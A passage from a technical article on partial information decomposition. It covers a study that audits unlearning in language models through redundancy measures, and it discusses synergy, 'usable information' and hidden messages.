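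A full decomposition would report the two parts separately. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) comes closest to this. It studies unlearning, which alters a model to make it forget part of its training data. The sources were the model's activations before and after unlearning, and the target was whether a text belonged to the data to be forgotten.

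Goel and colleagues used a redundancy measure that Kleinman and colleagues proposed in 2021. It uses two predictors, one for each source, trained to be as accurate as possible while agreeing on every example. The redundancy is the target's entropy minus the predictors' average remaining uncertainty about the target. Goel and colleagues used linear predictors, so their result measures the information that linear predictors can use.

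In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, left 0.41 bits of redundancy, which is information present both before and after unlearning. The most successful method, RMU, left 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the data had 0.002. Across three model families, this residual information correlated with the success of attacks that recover forgotten data (0.45 to 0.71). A standard test of whether a text was in the training data had lower correlations (0.24 to 0.51).

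The exact amounts are less reliable. The redundancy and the information unique to the original model should add up to all the information in the original model, so their sum should be the same whichever method is applied afterwards. But for Llama, the reported sums range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits.

Goel and colleagues did not report synergy values. To calculate them, researchers would also need to train a nonlinear predictor that reads both sources together. For the 1,000-letter text with a 128-bit key, a practical reader gets nothing from the ciphertext or the key alone but all 1,500 bits from both together. Usable synergy would be 1,500 bits, as the original idea of a hidden message suggests. Ordinary synergy can never exceed the entropy of the key, so proofs about ordinary information don't automatically apply to usable information.

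Some definitions of PID could account for a reader's limited computing power. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) motivates its measure with an agent that obtains information through different channels and uses it to make better decisions. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) builds on this approach and defines redundancy as the most information that any variable can carry about the target while being less informative than every source. It leaves the meaning of "less informative" open, and each choice gives a different measure. One choice would be to call a variable less informative if it is never more useful to a reader with a fixed amount of computing power. No published study appears to have developed this into a measure of synergy and tried it on hidden messages.
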